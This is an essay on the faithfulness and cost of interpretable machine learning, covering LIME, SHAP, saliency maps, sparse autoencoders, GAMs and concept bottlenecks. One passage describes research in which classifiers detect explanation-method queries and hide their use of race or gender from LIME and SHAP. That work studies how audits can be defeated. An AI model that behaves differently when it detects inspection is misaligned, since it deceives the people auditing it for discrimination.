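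LIME makes real interventions on the input, but the user sees only a formula fitted to the results. The formula can fit badly if the model behaves irregularly even on close variants of the input. Its features may also be unable to express what the model responds to. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photos "retro", which no list of image patches could explain. They suggest measuring how well the formula fits and showing users the result.

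Even a rough explanation can be very useful, because it can show what a model relies on, which an accuracy figure alone cannot. One text classifier distinguished messages about Christianity from messages about atheism with 94% accuracy. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which appeared in 22% of the training messages, almost always in the atheism class.

SHAP divides the difference between a model's prediction and its average prediction among the input features. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, took the rule for dividing it from game theory. Features join one at a time, each receives credit for the change in the expected prediction when it joins, and the method averages this credit over every possible order of joining. With M features, the credit for feature i is

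φ_i = Σ [|S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M!] × [F(S with i) − F(S)],

where the sum runs over every set S of features that excludes i, and F(S) is the expected prediction for someone who knows only the features in S. Twenty features already have more than a million subsets, so practical versions sample some of them and estimate the credits by weighted regression, much as LIME does.

In the invented driving model, the vision signal v and the written reason r are the two inputs to the braking formula, and we compare a drive with a pedestrian in view to a clear road. For the weighted sum 0.9v + 0.1r, SHAP correctly gives vision a credit of 0.9 and the reason 0.1. If the formula instead takes the smaller of the two values, the input added second gets all the credit, and if it takes the larger, the input added first does. Averaged over both orders, each input gets 0.5 under either rule, even though deleting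 the reason releases the brakes under the smaller-value rule and does nothing under the larger-value rule.

The credits also depend on what "expected prediction" means. Suppose pedestrians appear on half of all drives, so that the average braking force is 0.5. Lundberg and Lee define F(S) as the average prediction over cases that share the known features. On every drive where r is 1, v is 1 too, so knowing that either one is 1 raises the expected braking force to 1. The two inputs therefore receive equal credit of 0.25 each, whatever their weights in the formula, even if the reason's weight is zero.

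To make the calculation practical, Lundberg and Lee allow an approximation that fills in the unknown features as if they were independent of the known ones. This amounts to setting r rather than observing it, and the credits become 0.45 for vision and 0.05 for the reason, which is the right proportion. Unlike the exact definition, the approximation is causally faithful here, but it evaluates the model on combinations of inputs that never occur on real drives.

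A gradient saliency map is computed from the original image alone. The method runs the image through the network once, then works backwards through the layers to calculate ∂S/∂x_i, the rate at which the class score S changes with each pixel x_i, and displays the size of each rate as brightness. These rates describe only the effect of tiny changes, which can be very different from the effect of removing something. If a score is the smaller of 1 and 2x, and x is currently 1, the gradient is zero, although setting x to 0 would reduce the score from 1 to 0. A variant called integrated gradients averages the gradient along a path from a baseline image to the real one, then multiplies by the difference between the two images. In this example, with a baseline of 0, the result is 1, which equals the fall in the score when x is removed.

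### Tests that damaged these methods

If a saliency map reflects what a network has learned, destroying that learning should change the map. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this by replacing a network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output backwards, and recomputing the map at each stage. They also trained networks on images with shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95% of the labels, and compared their maps with those from networks trained on the true labels.

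Plain gradients changed substantially in both tests, as did GradCAM, which uses gradients at the last image-processing layer instead of at the pixels. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative values on the way back through the network, produced almost the same map no matter how much of the network Adebayo and colleagues randomised. They point out that an edge detector, which involves no model or training, produces strikingly similar pictures.

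After the researchers randomised several blocks of the network, the integrated gradients map still showed the outline of a bird, but the signs of its values no longer matched the original map. The method multiplies gradients by pixel values, so the image remains visible in the map whatever the network does. Someone inspecting the map by eye could easily mistake the outline for evidence about the classifier.

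*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) weakened the case against guided backpropagation by showing that the outcome of the randomisation test depends on the images and the task. When images contained two objects and only one determined the label, guided backpropagation and plain gradients both highlighted that object and passed the test. A method that fails on one dataset may therefore still reveal something about the model on another.

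Passing the randomisation test is also weak evidence, since plain gradients pass and still miss the effect of removing a feature. Researchers still sometimes conclude too much from the test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) treats low similarity between maps before and after randomisation as evidence that the highlighted regions are what the model sees, but low similarity shows only that the maps depend on the weights.

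In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) built models to deceive the other two methods. LIME and SHAP query a model with altered records, which look different from real ones, so the researchers trained a detector to tell the two apart and used it to switch between two rules. If a record looked real, the model used only a sensitive attribute to make its decision. If the record looked altered, the model used something innocuous, such as an invented column unrelated to race.

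The researchers did this with data on 6,172 criminal defendants, 1,994 communities and 1,000 loan applicants. The sensitive attribute was race in the first two datasets and gender in the third. They report that neither LIME nor SHAP flagged this attribute as important for any test case. *SHLIME* (2025) is a later attempt to foil such attacks.

Most models have no hidden switch, but the attack exposes a weakness that affects them too. Nothing in particular about training makes a model behave the same way on altered records as on real ones, so an explanation fitted to altered records may describe behaviour that never occurs in use. A more careful intervention would probably have caught the discriminatory models. Changing only the recorded race of a real defendant produces a record that still looks real, so the model would usually still apply the racist rule and its prediction would flip.

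*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) supports this more direct approach with a mathematical result. It proves that, for model classes as flexible as neural networks, any attribution method that is both complete and linear can fail to beat random guessing when people use it to infer how the model behaves. A method is complete if the credits it assigns to input features add up to the difference between the prediction and a baseline. It is linear if its credits for a sum of two models equal the sum of their separate credits. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

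The braking rules are a small example of how this can happen. Someone who sees equal credits of 0.5 can only guess whether deleting the written reason would release the brakes, because both the smaller-value and larger-value rules produce those credits. The theorem allows for accurate attributions, and those for the weighted sum were exactly right, but the user can't tell from the credits alone which situation applies. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend choosing a concrete question and then running the model repeatedly to answer it. For the brakes, a single run with r set to 0 is enough.

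### Must a faithful explanation be the whole model?

Rudin objects that an explanation matching the model everywhere would make the model redundant, and this applies even to a post hoc method that passes all these tests. She therefore recommends building a readable model from the start. Ribeiro and colleagues, who introduced LIME, concede much of this. They write that an explanation often cannot be completely faithful unless it is a complete description of the model, so they aim only for faithfulness near a single input.

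The invented driving model supports the reply that an explanation can be partial and still true. For the weighted sum, the statement "On this drive, setting the reason to 0 lowers the braking force by 0.1" is exactly true, and anyone with access to the model can check it. No one could use it to predict the braking on other drives, so it could not replace the model.

The reply works only if the explanation makes its scope clear, and popular methods often don't. LIME shows its user a list of weights but not the neighbourhood of altered inputs for which they hold. A doctor who reads that a patient's headache raised the predicted chance of flu will naturally expect a headache to do the same for the next patient. Ribeiro and colleagues warn against this inference, because a feature can matter near one input without mattering in general.

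Some questions also need a broad answer. An official who wants to know whether a model ever discriminates by race learns little from a true statement about one defendant. A narrow explanation can be perfectly faithful without reducing the model's performance, but it may leave out what people need to know.

### Replacing a network's activations with readable features

Researchers who study how language models work internally try to make broader claims, such as which concepts a layer uses across all kinds of text. They work with activations, the values that a network's units produce for a given input. A single unit often responds to several unrelated things, so its value is hard to interpret.

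A sparse autoencoder is a small additional network that rewrites a layer's activations in more readable terms. It learns a large dictionary of directions, called features, and represents each set of activations h as a sum of a few of them:

z = σ(W_in h + b_in)

ĥ = W_out z + b_out.

Here z records how strongly each feature is active, ĥ is the reconstruction, and σ is a function that sets many of the values in z to zero. In the standard version, training minimises ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁. The first term penalises reconstruction error and the second penalises feature activity, so a larger λ gives a sparser description. Researchers then name each feature, for example "legal language", based on the text that activates it.

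Inspecting the features leaves the language model unchanged. The trade-off returns when researchers test whether the features are sufficient, by replacing h with ĥ and running the rest of the network, because the network then loses whatever the autoencoder failed to capture. Researchers usually measure this loss by the rise in cross-entropy, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the piece of text that actually came next. A rise of 0.1 means the geometric mean of p fell by about 10%.

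Many papers instead report the share of cross-entropy "recovered", which can make the damage look small. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) defines it as

(CE_zero − CE_recon) / (CE_zero − CE_clean),

where CE_clean is the loss of the intact model, CE_recon the loss with reconstructed activations, and CE_zero the loss with all the activations at that point set to zero. Suppose, with invented numbers, that these losses are 3.0, 3.2 and 11.0. The score is then 97.5%, because zeroing the activations is so destructive that almost anything looks good beside it. But a rise of 0.2 increases perplexity, which is e raised to the cross-entropy, by 22%.

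A substitution in one layer can do very little damage. *WriteSAE* (2026) studied a model that carries a running memory through the text. When learned features replaced the model's own updates to that memory in one layer, perplexity rose by less than 1%.

The performance loss depends on where the substitution takes place. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained autoencoders throughout Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model from Alibaba. Performance suffered most when they replaced the outputs of the attention components. At the other locations, performance was good in layers 0 and 1, dropped markedly in layers 2 to 4, and then gradually improved. Allowing around 160 active features instead of 80 generally reduced the loss, but it also doubled the number of features to read in each description.

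That extra accuracy hardly appeared in the variance explained, the other common score, which measures how closely ĥ matches h. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) shows that this score can be very misleading. In the middle layers of many language models, a few enormous activations put most of the variance along one direction, so an autoencoder that reconstructs this direction well scores high even if it reconstructs everything else badly. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the paper's autoencoders explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside that direction.

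The same direction can also mislead a causal test. Delisle and Tan ranked an autoencoder's features by how much the loss rose when they set each one to zero. In GPT-2, removing a single feature could raise perplexity by 17%. Yet an average of 47 of the 50 most important features had no match in a second autoencoder trained from a different random start, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random. Several features together reconstructed the dominant direction, while their remaining parts cancelled out. Removing one of them upset the cancellation, which accounted for nearly all the damage in the models where they checked. The large effects therefore reflected how the autoencoder had divided up the activations, and were poor evidence that the language model itself used those features.

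Delisle and Tan remove the dominant direction before training the autoencoder and add it back unchanged afterwards. Important features then recur much more reliably, and the damage from substitution falls by up to 44%. The features no longer explain the part of the activation that was removed, but they describe the rest better. These results suggest that some of the damage comes from poor autoencoders and will shrink as methods improve.

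A transcoder replaces a computation itself, not just its result as an autoencoder does. It takes the input to one of the network's MLP blocks, which process each position in the text separately, and predicts the block's output using a small number of active features. In a cross-layer transcoder, features from one layer can also contribute to the outputs of all later blocks. Researchers can then trace how features affect one another as the model produces an answer.

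When Ameisen and colleagues (2025) replaced every MLP block in an 18-layer language model with cross-layer transcoders, the model's top prediction stayed the same on only about 50% of prompts, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026). The experiment left the attention components in place, so even this degraded model was only partly readable. Training the transcoders also takes a lot of computing. Barez and colleagues estimate that a full set for Gemma-2-9B, a mid-sized Google model, would need about 3,844 hours on an H100, a high-end AI chip.

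Researchers can make the replacement model match the original exactly on a chosen prompt. They store the original's attention patterns and scaling factors, then add a correction at each layer for whatever the features missed. But these corrections would produce an exact match however poor the features were, so the match is no evidence that the explanation is faithful. The size of the corrections is more informative because it measures how much the features missed.

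The substitution loss is an imperfect measure of what an explanation misses. As with other interventions, unfamiliar internal values can themselves cause damage, and an average can hide rare failures. A low loss also doesn't show that people named the features correctly. Still, it quantifies Rudin's objection. People who keep using the original model lose no performance, but the features explain only part of what it does. To make the explanation cover every MLP computation, they would have to run the replacement, and in the 18-layer experiment its top prediction differed from the original model's on about half of the prompts.

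## Do readable models match opaque ones on tabular data?

Rudin's argument for training a readable model from the start is strongest for tabular data, where each row is a case, such as a person or a loan, and each column is a meaningful feature. The best readable models do nearly as well as boosted trees such as XGBoost at picking a category, but fall further behind at predicting a quantity. Newer neural networks for tables have widened the gap between readable and opaque models on both tasks.

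### Trees, scorecards and additive models

A decision tree makes a prediction from the answers to a series of questions about each case, such as "Is the person under 21?" A sparse tree has few questions. CART, an algorithm from 1984, builds a tree by choosing the question that looks best at each step without reconsidering earlier ones, so it can miss a better tree of the same size. In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, Rudin (2025) reports that newer algorithms can find accurate sparse trees within minutes, even on large datasets. She thinks Breiman, the statistician behind CART, wrongly attributed his algorithm's limits to decision trees in general.

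A scoring system gives a few whole-number points for each fact about a case and adds them up, which a doctor or loan officer can do by hand. A generalised additive model, or GAM, also adds up contributions, but each one can be any function of its feature:

score = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_p(x_p).

Each function in a GAM can be plotted as a curve. In a linear model, the predicted risk of rearrest must change at a constant rate with age, whereas a GAM's curve can fall and then level off, which Rudin considers more realistic. The explainable boosting machine (EBM) is a popular GAM that builds its curves from many small trees.

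Suppose a GAM predicts loan defaults from an applicant's number of late payments and the percentage of their credit limit they use. The score starts at −2. One late payment adds 0.8, and two or more add 1.5. Using over 70% of the limit adds 0.9, and using under 30% subtracts 0.5. The probability of default is 1/(1 + e^(−score)). An applicant with one late payment who uses 80% of the limit scores −2 + 0.8 + 0.9 = −0.3, which gives a 43% chance of default.

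In the explanation "the late payment added 0.8", the 0.8 is a term in the sum that produced the score. If we set late payments to zero and change nothing else, the score falls by exactly 0.8 and the probability falls to 25%. LIME's weights hold only near one input, but this statement about the score is true for every applicant. The effect on the probability varies, and for someone using 20% of the limit, the same late payment raises the probability from 8% to 15%.

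*How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (2020) reports that different GAM algorithms yielded different insights, so a curve that describes its own model exactly may still misdescribe the borrowers in the data.

The additive form also excludes interactions, where the effect of one feature depends on another. For example, the driving model brakes by the smaller of its vision signal v and its written reason r. Over the four combinations of 0 and 1, the best additive fit by least squares is −0.25 + 0.5v + 0.5r, which is off by 0.25 every time. If the car only needs a yes or no, with a cutoff at 0.5, the same formula is right in all four cases. But an additive formula would fail even at yes or no if the car had to brake when exactly one of the two signals was 1. According to *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026), GAMs give up performance for readability on datasets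 where high-order interactions dominate. Adding a term for a pair of features fixes the two-feature cases, but the reader then has to study a surface instead of two curves.

### Why noise favours simple models

Rudin's claim that accuracy rarely requires opacity rests on the size of the Rashomon set. Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, define it as

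R(F, θ) = {f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f̂) + θ},

where F is the class of models under consideration, L(f) is the share of training examples that f gets wrong, and f̂ is the best model in F on those examples. With θ = 0.01, the set contains every model within one percentage point of the best accuracy. Rudin expects a large set to include a simple model because, if it contains a complicated function along with everything close to it, some of those neighbours are probably simpler. This requires that simple functions can approximate complicated ones well on the task.

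Noise helps to explain why so many models end up nearly tied. Two people with identical records may differ in whether police arrest them again, perhaps because one of them found a job. Suppose chance flips each yes/no outcome with probability ρ, below one half. A model with error e on the original outcomes then has error

ρ + (1 − 2ρ)e.

With ρ = 0.2, error rates of 5% and 7% become 23% and 24.2%. The gap shrinks from 2 percentage points to 1.2, so more models fall within any fixed margin of the best one.

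Noise also makes the remaining gap harder to measure. In this example, the variance of the better model's error per case rises from 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.048 to 0.23 × 0.77 = 0.177. With 400 test cases, the standard error of its measured error rate roughly doubles, from 1.1 to 2.1 percentage points.

Semenova and colleagues argue that this rise in variance makes models generalise worse. Analysts notice this on validation data and switch to a simpler class of models, such as shallower trees, where a larger fraction of the models is close to the best. The researchers call this fraction the Rashomon ratio. They found on 19 datasets that it grew as the class became simpler, and they proved the same for decision trees under certain assumptions. When they added noise to real datasets, cross-validation chose shallower CART trees.

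This argument is mostly about the Rashomon ratio, although the result is often summarised as "noise makes the Rashomon set large". The ratio can rise simply because the analyst has discarded the complicated models in its denominator, so a high ratio doesn't show that the best simple model is as good as the best complicated one. The evidence for that is the validation step, where the simpler class performed better. That outcome depends on the amount of data, because with enough rows a complicated model can learn a real pattern through the noise. Semenova and colleagues also show that, within a fixed model class, the predictions of the near-best models tend to differ more as noise increases, which suggests a more varied set.

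The source of the noise also matters. If the outcomes themselves are random, the worse model in the example really is only 1.2 points worse at predicting what happens. If clerks recorded one outcome in five wrongly, it is still 2 points worse at predicting what happened, but the recording errors shrink the measured gap to 1.2 points.

Rudin limits her claim to noisy problems. She points out that image recognition has little noise, because an image of a chair always has a chair in it, and she accepts that complex neural networks dominate there. Her argument therefore gives no reason to expect that a network that steers by camera can be made readable without losing performance.

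### Where readability must cost something

The best readable model cannot have lower error than the best model overall, either on the training data or on new cases. Dziugaite and colleagues describe a second disadvantage of readable models, which applies to tasks with little noise. Let C be the capacity of a class of models, roughly how many different patterns it can fit, and m the number of training examples. The usual bound on the gap between training error and true error shrinks like √(C/m), but it can shrink like C/m if the class contains a nearly perfect model. With C = 100 and m = 10,000, and ignoring constants, the bound is then 0.01 instead of 0.1. If a readable class contains no nearly perfect model, its bound shrinks at the slower rate, which can outweigh the benefit of its smaller capacity.

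For some problems, mathematicians have worked out exactly or almost exactly how much worse a readable solution can be. One is k-medians clustering, which divides unlabelled points into k groups, each with a centre, and tries to minimise the total distance from the points to their centres. A readable clustering uses a decision tree with k leaves, where every question compares a single feature with a threshold. The "price of explainability" is the worst-case ratio of the smallest total distance a readable clustering can achieve to the smallest that any clustering can achieve.

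A readable clustering can have a larger total distance from points to their centres than the best clustering. Suppose k centres are at random corners of a cube with d dimensions, where d is large, and around each centre are d points that each differ from it in one coordinate. Every point is at distance 1 from its centre, so the best clustering has a total distance of dk. A readable clustering uses a tree, which separates the centres by splitting on one coordinate at a time. For every centre it applies to, each split cuts off the point that differs in that coordinate and leaves it with centres about d/2 away. A full level of the tree therefore adds about k × d/2 to the total, and separating k centres takes at least log₂ k levels. The readable clustering's total distance is about ½ log₂ k times that of the best one, or twice as large with 16 groups.

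*Explainable k-Means and k-Medians Clustering* (2020) proved a lower bound of this order. *The Price of Explainability for Clustering* (Gupta, Pittu and colleagues, 2023) then settled almost completely how much explainability can worsen k-medians clustering. In the worst case, it multiplies the lowest achievable total distance between points and their centres by at most 1 + (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(k − 1)), which is about 3.8 for ten groups. For large k, the factor reaches nearly ln k on some datasets. A simple algorithm achieves the upper bound on average by choosing thresholds at random among those that separate centres. For k-means, which squares the distances, the worst-case factor is much higher, between the order of k and the order of k ln ln k.

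These are worst cases on data designed to make trees perform badly. Gupta and colleagues note that practical datasets often have good readable clusterings. The proofs rule out a general guarantee that readability never reduces performance, but a hospital can't use them to estimate how much performance it would lose on its own records.

### What the comparisons found

Rudin claimed in 2018 that the three-rule model for predicting rearrest performs about as well as COMPAS, a proprietary risk score that American courts use. That is a striking result for a model simple enough to memorise, but COMPAS is only one opaque model, and matching it doesn't show that the rules perform as well as the best opaque model on the same records.

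The credit example comes from a public competition with data from FICO, an American credit-scoring company. Entrants had to predict loan defaults with a black box model and then explain it. Rudin's team instead built sparse models, including scoring systems that fit on a single slide. These matched the black boxes, according to INFORMS's *Amazing Things Come from Having Many Good Models* (2026), an account of a talk she gave to that professional society. It gives no accuracy figures, so it's hard to say how close the match was.

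In *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-Off*, Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2026) ran a much broader test, comparing seven GAMs with seven commonly used machine learning models on 20 tabular datasets. They tuned the models extensively and cross-validated the results, which took 68,500 runs. They conclude that there is no strict trade-off between performance and interpretability on tabular data. That conclusion would still be consistent with GAMs performing slightly worse on average.

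*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* covers far more data. It compares 16 readable methods on 137 regression datasets, where the target is a quantity, and 79 classification datasets, where it is one of two categories. It includes no opaque models, so it cannot measure how much performance readable models lose by comparison. In regression, EBMs and symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula, did best, while linear models were near the bottom. In classification, EBMs had only a slight advantage and most methods overlapped. Anyone who uses linear regression to represent readable models will therefore overstate how far they fall short of opaque ones, at least when predicting quantities.

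*Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning* (Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum, 2026) has the most useful figures. It tests readable and opaque models on four collections of classification datasets, with at most 1,600 training rows each. The table gives average accuracy in per cent. CatBoost is a boosted-tree model like XGBoost.

| Collection (datasets) | Logistic regression | EBM | XGBoost | CatBoost | TabICLv2 |
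|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC-18 (69) | 76.4 | 84.0 | 84.2 | 84.9 | 87.2 |
| TabArena-Lite (38) | 80.6 | 86.5 | 86.3 | 86.6 | 88.0 |
| TALENT (181) | 73.8 | 77.9 | 79.4 | 79.9 | 83.0 |
| BeyondArena (98) | 78.0 | 82.5 | 81.6 | 82.4 | 83.9 |

With each collection weighted by its number of datasets, the EBM was about 5 points more accurate than logistic regression, a linear method, and about 1 point less accurate than CatBoost. It roughly tied with CatBoost on two collections and was 2 points less accurate on the largest. These results support a modest version of Rudin's claim for classification. The EBM compared less well on regression, where its average error across 119 datasets was 12% higher than CatBoost's, though only about 2% higher than XGBoost's.

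TabICLv2, in the last column, is a tabular foundation model, a neural network pretrained on many other tables. It takes a new dataset's labelled rows and the row to predict as input, and needs no further training. The EBM was about 3.5 points less accurate than TabICLv2 in classification, and its average regression error was 25% higher.

Other comparisons also favour these models, but not on every dataset. In *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), TabPFN averaged 0.854 on 49 classification datasets and XGBoost averaged 0.828, with a 95% interval for the difference of 0.010 to 0.047. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) reports that a later version, TabPFN-3, ranked borrowers by risk of default better than CatBoost on 13 of 14 datasets. But in *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026), XGBoost beat TabPFN-3 on two sets of intensive-care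 records, by 0.819 to 0.792 and 0.792 to 0.759, and lost to it on small datasets about diabetes and heart disease.

The credit results are difficult for Rudin's argument. Loan default is one of her standard examples of a noisy problem, and she wrote in 2025 that complex neural networks had not improved performance on many such problems because they could not. The number of wins doesn't show how large the improvement was, but it is hard to explain if all good models perform about equally well.

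Still, the whole gap between an EBM and a foundation model isn't the cost of readability. The foundation model has learned from other tables, and the EBM has seen only the 1,600 rows in front of it, so they are not a matched pair. Eisenberg and colleagues' own method, TICL³, comes closer to one, because it uses TabICLv2 to construct a readable formula:

1. Fit one linear formula to TabICLv2's predictions across the whole dataset.
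2. For a new case, use TabICLv2's internal representation to find the 400 most similar training rows.
3. Fit a second linear formula to the errors that the first one makes on those rows.
4. Add the two formulas and use the result to make the prediction.

Across the four collections, TICL³ was on average 1.1 points less accurate than TabICLv2. On CC-18, when both used a single copy of the network, TICL³ was 1.5 points less accurate. The gap was 1.0 points with a faster configuration of TICL³ that used only 30 neighbours.

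The method gives up some faithfulness for the extra accuracy. The contributions in the final formula add up exactly to the score, but changing a feature can change which rows the method retrieves, and therefore the formula. Eisenberg and colleagues acknowledge that a prediction may depend on a feature whose coefficient is zero. If a bank raised an applicant's recorded income, the displayed coefficient might not correctly predict the change in score. The loan GAM does not have this problem because it uses the same curves for everyone.

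Eisenberg and colleagues also found that higher accuracy came with lower explanation quality. On ten datasets, the shared linear formula alone was 76.1% accurate, and adding the local correction raised this to 89.9%. But the shared formula did better on two tests of its explanations. In one, the researchers replaced features with their averages, starting with those that most supported the prediction, and checked how consistently the prediction's probability fell. The correlation was 0.61 for the shared formula and 0.53 for the corrected one. The other test measured how often a new classifier, given only the features that the explanation selected, reproduced the model's predictions. It did so 95.4% of the time for the shared formula and 88.8% for the corrected one. This compares only two versions of one method. A simple formula is also easier to imitate whether or not its explanations are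 better, so I would not judge explanations by such scores alone.

### Allocating donor kidneys

*When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* measures how much performance is lost by using a readable model for a single high-stakes decision. American hospitals receive offers of donor kidneys in order of their waiting patients' priority. Nearly 30% of recovered kidneys never reach a patient, and many of these deteriorate while offers continue. Skipping ahead in the order might save a hard-to-place kidney, but it is unfair to the patients who are passed over.

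The researchers trained models on 100,674 kidneys to predict the probability p that one of the first 100 offers would succeed. They set a penalty of 1 for wrongly keeping a kidney in the normal order and 0.5 for needlessly skipping that order. The expected penalty is therefore 1 − p for keeping to the order and 0.5p for skipping it. These are equal at p = 2/3, so a kidney should stay in the normal order if p is higher than that.

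Accuracy rose as the models became harder to read, from 78.8% for a CART tree to 80.1% for a random forest, which averages many trees, and 81.5% for XGBoost. To keep the decisions readable, the researchers combined the CART tree with 80 rules from the forest. A rule could decide only if the 99% confidence interval for its estimate of p lay entirely on one side of 2/3. XGBoost made the decision if the tree and the forest's rules disagreed or if neither could decide.

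Rules decided 93.5% of the 21,574 test kidneys, and XGBoost decided the rest. The average cost was 0.143, which is 9.1% higher than the 0.131 when XGBoost decided every case. For the kidneys that rules decided, the increase was slightly higher, about 10%, because XGBoost decided the others under both systems. Among 2,738 unused kidneys of reasonable quality, the combined system flagged 1,920 for faster placement and XGBoost alone flagged 2,079. The difference of 159 is not a count of lost transplants, because flagging a kidney doesn't ensure that anyone can use it.

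The researchers could also check the rules against medical knowledge. An AI agent compared 113 of the rules with published studies. It recommended keeping 62, referring 43 to physicians and considering the opposite action for eight. Six of those eight concerned donors with acute kidney injury, whose kidneys may do better than past refusals suggest. The agent chose its own literature and criteria, so its recommendations need clinical review. But if doctors used to reject good kidneys, some of the 9.1% penalty comes from not repeating their mistakes.

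### Is a 200-term additive model still readable?

Most of the evidence for readable models concerns GAMs with any number of terms. Rudin's standard is stricter, since she calls a model simple if it fits on an index card or a sheet of paper. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* limited its trees to a depth of six, which allows at most 64 leaves, because deeper trees would typically have hundreds or thousands of nodes. A GAM with 200 curves would fail Rudin's test, and adding a term for every pair of features would give it another 19,900 surfaces.

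Such a model is still its own faithful explanation. Each curve gives the exact effect of its feature on the score, so a loan officer can look up how one late payment changed the score without reading the other 199 curves. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* calls this property decomposability and distinguishes it from simulatability, a person's ability to work through the whole model.

When someone asks why the model refused a loan, software usually lists only the few largest contributions, which can mislead. Suppose the five largest add a total of 1.5 to an applicant's risk score and the other 195 subtract 0.01 each. The small contributions together subtract 1.95, so the applicant's risk is below the baseline even though every contribution on the list raises it. Related features cause a similar problem. If 20 measures of debt each add 0.05, debt adds a full point to the score, but none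 of those measures would make the list.

A 200-term model therefore remains readable for questions about a single feature, but a short explanation of a whole decision has to omit most of the terms, and the reader needs to know how much those terms add up to. Sparse GAMs avoid this by using few terms, and Rudin says that they or sparse trees suffice for most noisy problems. The EBM results above cannot confirm this, because they measure how much performance is lost by adding up features separately, not how much is lost by making the model small enough to fit on a card.

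## What does it cost to pass a decision through named concepts?

A readable model of loan records can work directly with columns such as late payments, but a photograph has only pixels. A concept bottleneck model first converts the image into quantities that people have named, such as "bone spur" or "red wing", and then predicts the answer from those quantities alone. The model loses little accuracy if the named concepts cover everything the answer depends on. Otherwise, it either becomes less accurate or encodes extra information in the concept values, which then no longer mean what their names suggest.

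### How a concept bottleneck works

In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) built such models from ordinary image networks by resizing one layer to have one unit per concept. The network up to that layer, g, estimates the concepts from the image x. The rest, f, predicts the label from those estimates, so the prediction is f(g(x)). Training requires the correct concepts and label for each image, but prediction requires only the image.

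Koh and colleagues compared three ways of training the two parts:

- Independent training fits g to predict the concepts from images, and separately fits f to predict the label from the true concepts.
- Sequential training fits g first and then fits f to g's estimates, so f can adapt to g's mistakes.
- Joint training fits both at once by minimising the label loss plus λ times the sum of the concept losses. If λ is small, training can distort the concept values wherever that helps to predict the label.

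A person can also correct a concept when using the model. If a radiologist sees that a supposed bone spur is only a flaw in the image, she can set its value to zero and let f recompute the severity of the arthritis. Because f receives only the concept values, the resulting change in the prediction is the exact effect of changing the bone-spur value. It doesn't show that g computed the original value by detecting bone spurs.

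### What the first comparisons found

Koh and colleagues tested the design on 36,369 knee X-rays, using ten concepts, and on 11,788 bird photographs, using 112 concepts. The photographs come from CUB, a dataset that covers 200 species and is still the standard test. The X-ray errors below are root mean square errors on a severity scale from 0 to 3.

| Model | X-ray error | Wrong bird species (%) |
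|---|---|---|
| Independent bottleneck | 0.435 | 24.0 |
| Sequential bottleneck | 0.418 | 24.3 |
| Joint bottleneck | 0.418 | 19.9 |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5 |
| Ordinary network also trained to predict the concepts | 0.425 | 16.2 |

The bottleneck did not hurt performance on the X-rays, probably because radiologists use the same concepts to assess severity, but it reduced accuracy on the birds. The network in the last row is the fairest baseline because it learned from the same concept labels. Its error rate was 3.7 percentage points lower than the joint bottleneck's and about 8 points lower than those of the other two bottlenecks.

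Correcting two concepts reduced the X-ray error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. But in a joint model with λ = 0.01, replacing the concept estimates with their true values slightly increased the error. Independent models were the most accurate once all the concepts had been corrected, although they did slightly worse on X-rays without corrections. A developer choosing a model therefore has to judge whether people will make corrections.

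The bottleneck also reduced errors when image backgrounds changed. Koh and colleagues pasted each bird species onto its own type of background for training, then shuffled the backgrounds for testing. The ordinary network misidentified 62.7% of the birds and the joint bottleneck 48.2%. Each concept applied to several species and so appeared against several backgrounds in training, which made the background less useful for predicting the concept.

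### Why missing concepts force a choice

Suppose there are four equally common bird species, one for each combination of red or brown wings and hooked or straight beaks. The only named concept is "red wing". A model that passes on only the true wing colour narrows the choice to two species, so it is right half the time, however much training data it has.

The cost can be stated exactly using entropy, written H, which measures uncertainty in bits. Let Y be the label, X the image and C the concepts. If the image determines the concepts, then

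I(Y; X | C) = H(Y | C) − H(Y | X).

The left side is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much the image reduces uncertainty about the label once the concepts are known. The right side is the gap between the lowest cross-entropy achievable from the concepts alone and the lowest achievable from the image. In the bird example, one bit of uncertainty remains after learning the wing colour and none after seeing the image, so the bottleneck raises the lowest achievable cross-entropy by one bit. A concept set is incomplete when this gap is above zero.

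A model can avoid the loss through leakage, in this case by encoding the beak's shape in the wing score. It could give red-winged birds a score of 0.9 if the beak is hooked and 0.7 if it is straight, and brown-winged birds 0.3 and 0.1. The wing score is always right when rounded to yes or no, but its four values also identify the four species, so the model reaches 100% accuracy.

Leakage makes corrections unreliable. Koh and colleagues corrected each bird concept by setting its unit to the 95th percentile of its usual values if the concept was present and to the 5th if it was absent. Confirming that a straight-beaked bird has red wings would therefore move the red-wing score from 0.7 to 0.9. The model would then predict the hooked-beaked species, even though the person supplied only a true fact about the wings.

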